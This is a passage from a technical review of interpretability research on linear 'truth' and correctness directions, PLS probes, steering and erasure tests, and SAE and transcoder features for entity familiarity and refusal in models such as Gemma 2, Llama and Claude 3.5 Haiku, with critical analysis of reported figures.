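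The comparison across 14 models is also inconclusive, and the overall correlation between the share of known facts and the gap is close to zero. Vicidomini reports that within each family the gap shrinks as the share rises. This is true of the two Llama-3.2 models, where the share rises from 36% to 42% and the gap falls from 0.141 to 0.118, but not of IBM's two Granite models, where the share rises from 26% to 34% and the gap rises from 0.144 to 0.150. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B produces slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%) but has a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). Sorting individual facts by whether the model can produce them would be a more direct test than comparing averages.

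A control in the same preprint is relevant to every study that probes the end of a sentence. Removing the full stop made the answer itself the last token of each statement, and the average gap between one direction and the full probe shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. This made truth look almost one-dimensional. Vicidomini attributes the result to the answer words, since true and false statements could be told apart slightly better than chance even before the first layer.

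The preprint also examines how the direction changes after the layer where it works best. Setting the feed-forward outputs to zero over the next three layers raised the score in all nine models tested, by 0.053 to 0.211. Part of the gain in Qwen2.5-1.5B appeared only when Vicidomini fitted a new direction afterwards. Later layers partly overwrite the signal and partly move it to a different direction, so a direction found at one layer works poorly at another.

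### Truth and the model's belief

There is good evidence for a general truth direction for simple facts in the middle and later layers of capable models. A direction found using statements about sums also separates true from false statements about cities, and adding it to the model's activations can change whether the model judges a statement to be true. But almost all the labels in these experiments record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it, and the model probably gets most of these statements right. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stress, we can check on a map whether Bissau is in Congo, but that doesn't tell us what the model believes. On facts that the model knows, a direction for truth and a direction for the model's beliefs would give the same scores. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that a direction for what most people believe would too.

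The direction only partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's other conditions of coherence, uniformity and use. Agreement between a statement and its negation is a form of coherence, but it appears late in the model and does not show whether longer chains of reasoning are coherent. The direction is not fully uniform, because a short question can turn it by nearly 90 degrees. As evidence of use, Marks and Tegmark had the model grade a sentence someone else had written, which falls well short of showing that the model uses the same signal when generating its own text.

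The example of the estate agent and the termites raises a further difficulty because the house is fictional. A direction that marks the agent's denial as false is tracking what is true in the story, and what a character in a story believes can be just as coherent. Separating these possibilities requires statements that the model gets wrong. If the model firmly holds that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a direction for its beliefs should place that sentence among the true ones, but this would count as an error in every accuracy figure above.

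## A labelled subspace for right and wrong answers in eleven models

TruthfulQA is useful for finding statements that a model gets wrong because its 817 questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho et al., 2026) uses it to study eleven models from five families, ranging in size from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion).

For each question, the model received a correct answer and, separately, an incorrect one, and the residual stream was recorded at the last token. The model did not write the answers, so "correctness" here means nearly the same thing as the truth of a statement in the earlier experiments. The two answers to a question were always both in the training data or both in the test data, so a probe could not score well by memorizing questions.

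### Partial least squares

PCA looks for the direction along which activations vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) is its labelled counterpart. It looks for the direction whose projection has the largest covariance with the label:

$$w_1=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\operatorname{Cov}(w^\top x,\,y)^2 ,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the worked example with topic and truth, topic has a hundred times the variance of truth but no covariance with the label, so PLS picks truth where PCA picks topic.

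With only two groups, this first direction is the difference in means. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)=p(1-p)\,(\mu^+-\mu^-) .$$

The published figures are consistent with this. Cho and colleagues report AUROCs for one-component PLS and for the difference in means on rescaled activations in nine models, and the two match to the third decimal in every model (0.719 in GPT-2, for example, and 0.842 in Qwen2-7B).

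PLS then removes from the activations whatever the first projection accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder. The later components mostly correct the first for other properties that overlap with it, much as logistic regression does when it adjusts its weights. Adding components moves the result from a plain difference in means towards linear discriminant analysis.

In all eleven models, the AUROC on TruthfulQA peaked at 2 to 8 components and then fell. The table shows five of the models, with the best number of components in brackets.

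| Model | 1 component | Best | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 (8) | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (2) | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 |

Cho and colleagues' conclusion that correctness occupies a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions is stronger than the table supports. A linear classifier fitted in an eight-dimensional subspace still scores answers along a single direction, and the extra dimensions only give it more directions to choose from. The scores fall after the peak because of overfitting, as Cho and colleagues also say, so the position of the peak depends on the number of labelled answers as well as on the model. In a simpler sweep on Qwen2-7B, the peak was at 12 components for TruthfulQA and at 2 for a set of commonsense questions. Linear discriminant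 analysis, at the far end of the scale, reached only 0.549 in GPT-2, against 0.766 for five-component PLS.

The choice of layer mattered more than the number of components. In Mistral-7B, the score of five-component PLS rose from 0.52 at the bottom of the network to 0.92 at layer 23, while increasing the number of components from one to five at that layer added only 0.06. The best layer was the last one in the GPT-2 models and 46 to 75% of the way up the network in the larger models.

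### Comparing distances to two means

Inside the PLS subspace, the simplest classifier that Cho and colleagues tried needs only the average correct answer and the average incorrect one. If a new answer is at distance $d_+$ from the first and $d_-$ from the second, its score is

$$s=\frac{e^{-d_+}}{e^{-d_+}+e^{-d_-}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d_+-d_-}} .$$

An answer at distance 1 from the correct mean and 2 from the incorrect mean scores $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$. The score looks like a probability but depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every distance would raise it to 0.88, even though the answer's position relative to the two means would be the same.

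The rule is closely related to the difference in means, because

$$\|x-\mu^-\|^2-\|x-\mu^+\|^2=2(\mu^+-\mu^-)^\top x+\text{constant},$$

so the points at equal distance from both means are also the points where a projection onto $\mu^+-\mu^-$ crosses its threshold. In Qwen2-7B the rule reached 0.913 and logistic regression 0.910. Giving each group two or three means instead of one lowered the score to 0.886 and 0.897, so there was no sign that wrong answers fall into several separate clusters.

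The rule also works with few labels. In GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.78 with 200. Cho and colleagues say that 25 examples recover 90% of the full AUROC, but guessing already gives 0.5, so 25 examples gave about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that 200 gave.

### What the labels contribute

Labelled probes on the full activation scored between 0.80 and 0.97 across the models. Cho and colleagues compared them with several quantities that need no labels, including the length of the activation vector, its distance from the nearest cluster and how badly a small autoencoder reconstructs it. The label-free quantities scored between 0.51 and 0.62 in the three models they tested.

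That comparison exaggerates the value of labels, because each of these quantities measures how unusual an activation is, and a false answer need not produce an unusual activation. Contrast-consistent search is a better baseline, and it also needs no correctness labels. It reached only 0.54 in GPT-2, but it reached 0.80 in Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.94 for labelled probes, and 0.85 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.92.

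Cho and colleagues also report that PLS beat dimension reduction without labels, the family that includes PCA, in all eleven models. They explain that the directions with the highest variance need not separate right answers from wrong ones. PCA and PLS both produce dense directions, so the labels must account for PLS's advantage.

### Steering, erasure and alignment search

Cho and colleagues intervened on the activations in three ways, and they caution that the three don't establish the same thing. They first steered Qwen2-7B by adding the probe's direction at every token of layer 20 while the model answered 617 questions not used to find the direction. The error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.61 with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 0.52 with the strongest push towards "correct", a swing of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. Steering along a random direction or one at right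 angles to the probe changed the rate by less than a point.

The swing shows that the direction can influence what the model writes. Swings in five other models ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest, in Gemma-2-2B, could easily be noise, because the two control directions moved that model's error rate by 3.1 and 4.5 points the other way.

The grading is another weakness. An answer counted as correct if it shared more tokens with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so steering could raise the score by changing the model's wording. Cho and colleagues compared this method with Qwen2-7B as a judge on 300 questions and found that the two often disagreed.

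An erasure test removes a direction from the activations and checks whether a classifier can still find the answer. After Cho and colleagues removed one direction, detection fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested. They note that, in theory, removing one direction is always enough for a property with two values. A single projection can make the means of the two groups equal, and no linear classifier can then separate them reliably. So the test would have succeeded for any property that a probe can read, whether or not the model uses it.

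A second erasure method repeatedly fits a classifier and removes the classifier's direction. After 32 rounds, the AUROC was still 0.75 in Qwen2-7B and 0.73 in Llama-3.2-3B. Correctness can evidently be read from many directions, even though one well-chosen projection hides it.

Distributed alignment search is a method for estimating how many dimensions carry a property. It rotates the activations, swaps the first $k$ coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example, and adjusts the rotation until the swap flips the prediction. The best $k$ was between 1 and 5 in the five models tested. This result is Cho and colleagues' only evidence for their claim about the number of causal dimensions.

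However, the search flips the prediction of a classifier trained on stored activations. The language model does not run during the search, so the results show what the classifier needs but not what the model uses or whether its answers would change. The results also vary little with $k$. In Llama-3.2-3B the AUROC was 0.943 with one dimension and 0.944 with the best $k$, and in GPT-2-large one dimension was best. These results are consistent with a single direction.

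### From one set of questions to another

Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, transferred poorly to SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to check against evidence). The average AUROC for each of eight models was between 0.39 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. New probes trained on each dataset worked well in the larger models, which suggests that the TruthfulQA probes did not read a general signal for truth.

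Training on several datasets together and testing on a held-out one raised the average from 0.660 to 0.905 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.394 to 0.806 in Mistral-7B, but only from 0.509 to 0.561 in GPT-2-large. All the models below a billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones had instruction tuning, so either size or tuning could explain the difference. The improvement suggests that the larger models have a signal shared across datasets that training on TruthfulQA alone does not isolate, much as training on plain statements alone failed to separate the general truth direction from the one that flips with negation.

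The same probe did worse than chance on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, with AUROCs from 0.18 to 0.47. A score of 0.18 means that something the probe learned from TruthfulQA has the opposite relationship to correctness in HaluEval. Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores to the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions being nearly at right angles, but an unrelated direction should score about 0.5.

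A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.977 in GPT-2, where probes reached only 0.58 on science questions. HaluEval's hallucinated answers seem likely to differ from the correct ones in some superficial way, because GPT-2 is unlikely to have so much more knowledge about one set than the other.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar pattern in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the mean activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct answer, then averaged these differences to get a single direction. To answer a new question, they projected each candidate answer's activation onto this direction and picked the answer with the highest value. A logistic regression trained on the same examples scored within 2.1 percentage points of this method in every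 case.

When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for an empty answer instead of a wrong one, the direction mostly reflected that some answer was present. Gemma-2-2B then scored 27.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It scored 66.5% when they subtracted wrong answers, and 44.4% when they chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

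The ARC direction also helped on other exam questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B it raised accuracy by 20 points on high-school biology and 13.5 on world history. It added only 4.8 points on TruthfulQA, where a direction from TruthfulQA's own questions added 41.5. The ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to models having separate, nearly perpendicular directions for different kinds of correctness. Most cosines between the directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were below 0.17. But a small cosine does not predict that transfer will fail, because the science direction transferred to biology extremely well in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the cosine between the two was also below 0.16.

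Sampling noise would make the cosines too small. With $N$ examples and $m$ coordinates whose standard deviation is about $\sigma$, random variation alone gives the average difference a length of

$$\sigma\sqrt{m/N} .$$

For Llama-3.1-8B this is $\sigma\sqrt{4096/50}\approx9\sigma$, and Armstrong and colleagues report a total length of about $11\sigma$. Noise would then make up about two thirds of the vector's squared length. Two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.33, so a measured cosine of 0.10 could correspond to a true cosine near 0.3.

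They found the strongest separation between tasks in this model. The biology direction is even noisier because it comes from only 10 to 30 examples, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B it did no better on biology than log-probability. The directions for different tasks probably differ, but the evidence doesn't show that they are nearly independent.

One result from Llama-3.2-1B looks like an error. Armstrong and colleagues report that the two ways of subtracting gave almost the same direction at layer 12, which they interpret as a peculiarity of the architecture. At that layer, the highest-scoring answer was correct on 53.2% of questions and the lowest-scoring answer was correct on 54.0%. These figures add up to 107.2%, but the total should not exceed 100% unless scores tie, because the correct answer cannot otherwise score both highest and lowest.

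### Misconceptions and the model's own opinion

The advantage of reading activations instead of outputs depends heavily on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared the two-means rule with P(True), the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2-7B.

| Questions | P(True) | Two means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
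| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On ordinary questions, asking the model works about as well as reading its activations with labels, but on misconceptions it works far worse. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, also did poorly on misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.58.

Cho and colleagues explain that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output reflects "the belief rather than its correctness". If so, the probe cannot be reading the belief. For example, if the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the probe marks "Sydney" as wrong, the probe's correct label contradicts the model's belief.

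Armstrong and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar gap. They suggest that the model represents the truth internally but fails to route it to the output. In their five models, log-probability picked the right TruthfulQA answer 29 to 40% of the time, while the direction from 50 TruthfulQA questions did so 72 to 81% of the time.

Neither experiment can show which of these readings is right, because both take their labels from the benchmark. The output scores also don't show that the models firmly believe the misconceptions. If they did, P(True) would be higher for false answers than for true ones, and its AUROC would be far below 0.5. It was 0.477, which is close to chance, and Cho and colleagues got 0.64 for the same model in another comparison. The model probably treats some of the misconceptions as true and others as false. Log-probability is even less informative about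 belief, since a model can assign high probability to a popular saying that it would label a myth if asked.

A third possibility is that the probe detects how myths and corrections are worded. For example, a question about cracking one's knuckles might pair the correct answer "Nothing in particular happens" with the myth "You will get arthritis". If correct answers are more often denials, a probe can tell them from myths without any information about knuckles.

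Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation for the probe's performance, since length alone gave 0.54. They also tested the probe on paraphrases, where it still reached 0.926. But the paraphrases only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the original answer, so any difference in wording between true and false answers remained. If the probe relied partly on such differences, one would expect it to transfer poorly from TruthfulQA to other questions, as it did.

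A better test would first establish which misconceptions a model holds, for instance by asking about each one in many different ways. If a probe still marked the false answer as wrong for firmly held misconceptions, it would be tracking something other than the belief that guides the model's answers. If it succeeded only where the model's answers varied, it could well be tracking a belief that sometimes fails to reach the output.

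The two-means rule may detect whether the model treats an answer as right, rather than whether the answer is right. When Cho and colleagues tested the rule on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, it scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen. We would expect this drop if the rule tracked the model's own judgement, because the model would reject most wrong answers that a researcher supplies but often treats the wrong answers it chooses as right. Harder questions or a change of format could also explain the drop, so this evidence is only suggestive.

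Armstrong and colleagues saw a larger failure in free text. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's ARC direction had separated correct from incorrect supplied answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. They then had a model generate five answers to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and used the ARC direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the mismatch between short exam answers and full sentences, but have not yet tested a direction derived from full-sentence examples.

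### A direction for calibration

A direction can also relate to a model's confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Earlier work had linked calibration to components in the final layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) instead tracked calibration across the layers of several open-weight models and identified a low-dimensional calibration direction in the residual stream.

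Such a direction has a different purpose from the one in *The Confidence Manifold*, which studies correctness despite its title. Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of 90% and is right 70% of the time. Lowering every probability to 70% makes the model perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so their AUROC stays at 0.5. When Cho and colleagues trained the paper's probes on semantic entropy, the probes failed to identify incorrect answers.

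It is unclear how differently a model processes a question when it is uncertain. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities for five models and 12 datasets. The probability of the final answer changed across layers in much the same way whether the model was certain or uncertain. A calibration direction could still exist, because activations can encode uncertainty without altering how the answer's probability changes across layers.

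Training also affects how well output confidence works as a baseline. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers on question-answering tasks, and that instruction tuning systematically breaks this calibration. All the models above a billion parameters in Cho and colleagues' comparison were instruction-tuned, so a probe's advantage over output confidence may be smaller in base models of the same size.

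### One SAE feature against a whole vector

Cho and colleagues also tested whether single SAE features could replace the probe. They used a published dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 6 of GPT-2 small and correlated each feature's activation with the correctness labels. After correction for the number of tests, 307 features correlated significantly with the labels. Features associated with incorrect answers responded to hedging and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts.

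The strongest correlation was 0.238, which corresponds to $0.238^2\approx5.7\%$ of the variance in the labels. Cho and colleagues compare this with more than 35% for linear probes and conclude that the signal is spread over many features. That may be true, but they are comparing a single feature with a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. A single coordinate would probably look weak against the full probe too. Testing the sparse basis would require giving a classifier a group of features, as other researchers have done when predicting correctness.

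The layer also puts the SAE at a disadvantage. Cho and colleagues say they chose layer 6 because it was the deepest one with a ready-made dictionary, but GPT-2's best probe was at layer 11. The AUROC for correctness was only 0.704 halfway up the network, where the SAE was. That corresponds to about 13% of the variance if the scores in both groups are roughly normal with equal spread. By that estimate, the best single feature captures nearly half as much as the dense reading at a similar depth, instead of about a sixth. On the same assumption, explaining 35% of the variance would require an AUROC of 0.85, which is more than the 0.80 the paper gives for GPT-2's probe.

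At least one flaw favours the SAE feature over the probe. Picking the strongest of 24,576 correlations tends to overstate that feature's strength, so its share on new questions might be below 5.7%. The dictionary also may not have worked as intended. According to the paper, 2,706 features were active more than 10% of the time and another 21,857 between 1 and 10% of the time. At those rates, an input would activate at least 489 features on average, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan compared with PCA used 64 per token. The count may cover whole answers rather than single tokens, which would explain the difference. Otherwise, the activations probably did not match those the SAE was trained on, and the test would be weak evidence about SAEs in general.

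## Sparse features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku

The search for single SAE features that track correctness in GPT-2 gave weak results. Ferrando and colleagues searched for familiarity instead, and found single features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Adding or removing these features also changed how often the model refused to answer. Researchers at Anthropic later traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both groups studied familiarity rather than beliefs about particular facts, but the two are connected, since a model that has never encountered a basketball player can hardly have a belief about where he was born.

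### Labelling the entities and scoring the features

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 8,448 songs and 7,904 cities. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked its answers with approximate text matching. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

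This rule is stricter for some types than for others. Wikidata supplied three attributes for a player (birthplace, birth date and teams), so the model had to get two of the three right. For a film there were six, including genre and duration, which gave the model more chances to guess correctly by luck. Dropping entities with exactly one right answer also makes the remaining groups easier to separate than in ordinary use, where a model partly knows many entities.

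The researchers read the residual stream at the last token of the name. For each SAE feature $j$, they computed the share of known entities on which it was active and the share of unknown ones, and subtracted:

$$s_j^{\text{known}}=f_j^{\text{known}}-f_j^{\text{unknown}} .$$

The score for detecting unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. If a feature is active on 720 of 1,000 known players and 60 of 1,000 unknown ones, its separation score is 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The separation score ignores how strongly the feature is active, so it corresponds to an AUROC for the feature as an on-off detector:

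$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+s_j}{2} .$$

The feature in the example would have an AUROC of 0.83.

A feature with a high score on players may simply respond to famous athletes. To find more general features, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each type of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest:

$$\arg\max_{j}\;\min_{t}\;s_{j,t} ,$$

where $t$ is the type and $j$ ranges over the features of every layer. The table shows how this works for two invented features.

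| | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.575 | 0.10 |
| Feature B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.540 | 0.45 |

A has the higher average but is nearly useless for cities, and B is chosen under the rule. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, so that the chosen features would be specific to names.

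In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers of the two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. Features in earlier layers were more specialised and separated the groups less well.

### What the two features respond to

The search produced one feature for known entities and one for unknown entities in each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A human reader would recognise Michael Jordan despite the misspelling, but the feature seems to depend on whether the model has learned the name as written.

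Ferrando and colleagues had chosen the features by their scores on the training half of the data, so they also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The figures are the shares of these songs on which each feature was active.

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown | 53% | 55% | 76% |

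The difference has the expected direction in all three models, but in Gemma the unknown feature misses nearly half of the songs the model cannot know. In the 2B model, at least 41% of the songs activated neither feature, so an inactive unknown feature does not show that the model recognises a name. Some of the errors may come from the choice of songs, because new songs often reuse old titles, and Ferrando and colleagues accept that some titles may have appeared in the training data.

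A simpler explanation is that the features respond to predictable text. After "Michael", the token "Jordan" is easier to predict than a rare surname, so a feature that detected predictable tokens would look like a familiarity feature. Marks and Tegmark tried to exclude the same kind of confusion with their likely and unlikely endings. Ferrando and colleagues tested this explanation on web text by correlating each feature's activation with the probability the model had given the current token. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.067, which they call negligible.

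These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because a feature that is nearly always off cannot correlate strongly with anything that varies over all tokens. If we treat the feature as an on-off signal that is active on a share $q$ of the tokens, the correlation is

$$r=\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in average predictability between tokens with and without the feature, measured in standard deviations. The known feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067, which gives $\Delta\approx0.87$. That is a large difference. The same calculation gives about 0.66 for the 9B model but only 0.07 for Llama.

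Predictability could therefore explain part of what the known features in Gemma respond to. It explains the unknown features poorly, because the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation for them, and the measured correlations were close to zero in Gemma and slightly positive in Llama.

### Steering the model towards refusal

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown entities, for example by replying that it has no access to real-time information. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the familiarity features affect these refusals. In each test, they asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching the replies for a list of typical refusal phrases.

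Adding the unknown feature's direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse questions about famous people. The unmodified model answered that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but the steered model replied that it could not provide personal details such as birthplaces. Adding the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in some cases it led the model to invent facts. The model normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, was born. With the known feature added, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his date of birth as August 1, 1994.

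The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, adding the known feature did not reduce refusals at all.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream. In one of the paper's examples, the unsteered 2B model said Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200, 300 and 400, it declined to answer or said it could find no information about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name, and at 1,200 its reply began with nonsense. The main tests used strengths between 400 and 550, but in this example 200 was enough for a refusal, and more strength did not make refusal more reliable.

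As controls, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength. This controls for the size of the intervention but little else, because most SAE features have nothing to do with names or refusals. They added the direction at the last token of the name and also at the tokens after the question, where the model is about to begin its reply. Steering at those later tokens could cause part of the effect by directly promoting refusal, without changing how the model processes the name.

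Removing a direction avoids the problem of oversized pushes. If $d$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, one can change every matrix that writes to the residual stream by

$$W\;\rightarrow\;W-W d^\top d ,$$

after which nothing in the model can write along $d$. With $d=(0,1)$, for instance, a component that used to write (3, 4) now writes (3, 0). Removing the unknown feature's direction this way greatly reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B, and it reduced them in Llama as well. This is better evidence than the steering that the models normally use the direction when they decline to answer.

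Ferrando and colleagues found both features with dictionaries trained on the base model, which had not yet had the chat training that teaches a model to refuse. They infer that this later training made use of a familiarity signal that already existed. The result fits that account well, since they did not use refusals to search for the features.

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the SAE features with a dense direction. The baselines were all random features or random vectors, although the researchers could have subtracted the average activation for unknown entities from the average for known ones and steered with the result. The experiments therefore show that a single sparse feature is enough to change the model's behaviour, but not that a sparse dictionary was needed to find such a direction. Others have since studied dense readings of familiarity.

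### Less attention to the name

Familiarity also affects whether the model retrieves facts about an entity. Attention in a transformer is split into many heads, each of which moves information between tokens. Ferrando and colleagues confirmed in Gemma 2 that early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For "Kawhi Leonard", two of these later heads promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

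These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown feature at the last token of a known name, the heads paid less attention to it. Adding the known feature to an unknown name increased their attention. To test this across all later heads, they compared each feature with ten random SAE features on 100 prompts. The table shows how many comparisons found that the chosen feature changed attention significantly more in the expected direction.

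| Model | Known feature raises attention | Unknown feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown feature succeeded in nine of ten comparisons, though this is somewhat weaker evidence because it was tried after a first attempt failed. These tests used a steering strength of 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength used in the refusal tests. The objection that a very large vector disturbs everything therefore applies less to the attention results.

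Ferrando and colleagues also asked the 2B model whether it knew an entity, with prompts of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown feature to prompts about known entities moved the answer towards "No", and adding the known feature to prompts about unknown entities moved it slightly further towards "Yes". The features therefore affect the model's answers about its knowledge, but those answers are much less accurate than the features.

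### A separate feature for unknownness

The paper's second finding concerns correctness and comes from a different search, mainly in a different model. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the previous generation, questions from the same dataset. They excluded refusals and looked for features that differed between questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong. They left out basketball players because the model refused nearly all of those questions.

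The activations came from layer 13 of 18, at a token after the question and before the answer. The reading is therefore a prediction, since the model has not written anything yet. Because a feature may be active on both groups and differ only in strength, the researchers ranked features by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t_j=\frac{\bar a_j^{\text{correct}}-\bar a_j^{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2}{n_{\text{correct}}}+\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{n_{\text{error}}}}} .$$

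They again preferred features that did well on every type of entity. The best one separated correct from incorrect answers in the test set with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on statements about missing information, such as a fire's cause still being under investigation or a patient's condition not having been disclosed. It also raised the probability of words related to being unknown. Similar features appeared in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

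A signal that tracks only whether an entity is familiar could produce the same score, so the result does not establish that the model can tell when it is about to make a mistake. Suppose half the questions are about familiar entities, of which the model answers 80% correctly, and half are about unfamiliar ones, of which it answers 20% correctly. A perfect detector of familiarity would then be active for 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the errors. Its AUROC would be 0.80, higher than the observed 0.732, even though it contained no information about any particular answer.

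A better test would compare correct and incorrect answers about known entities only. Ferrando and colleagues plot the errors for known and unknown entities separately but give no AUROC for this comparison. They call the feature an uncertainty feature but did not test it against the entropy of the model's answers. Later work distinguishes features for uncertainty from features for error.

### How transcoder features differ from SAE features

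Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how familiarity leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a different kind of sparse feature, from a cross-layer transcoder.

An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts its output:

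$$a(x)W_{\text{dec}}+b\approx \text{MLP}(x) ,$$

where MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward layer. An SAE feature therefore describes something present in the residual stream, whichever earlier layers put it there. A transcoder feature describes a step in the computation, with an input that activates it and an output that it adds.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders because SAE features are hard to trace through a feed-forward layer. A feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so the effect of one feature on the next has no simple form. With a transcoder, the effect of one feature on a later one can be computed mostly by multiplying weights.

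In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)\approx\sum_{k\le\ell}a_k(x_k)\,W_{k\to\ell}+b_\ell .$$

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. They substitute it for the model's feed-forward layers to get what the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how features raise or lower one another, remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. They then test the graph by changing the same features in Claude itself.

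### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues began by testing Claude 3.5 Haiku on Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. When they gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

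The graph for the apology has two competing paths. Features for sports push the model to name a sport, while a stronger path through a group of "can't answer" features pushes it to apologise. The "can't answer" features are probably on by default, because they get much of their input from features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further, and these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

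If refusal is the default, something has to suppress it before the model can answer. In the graph for "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These general features suppress the "can't answer" features, which were inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin.

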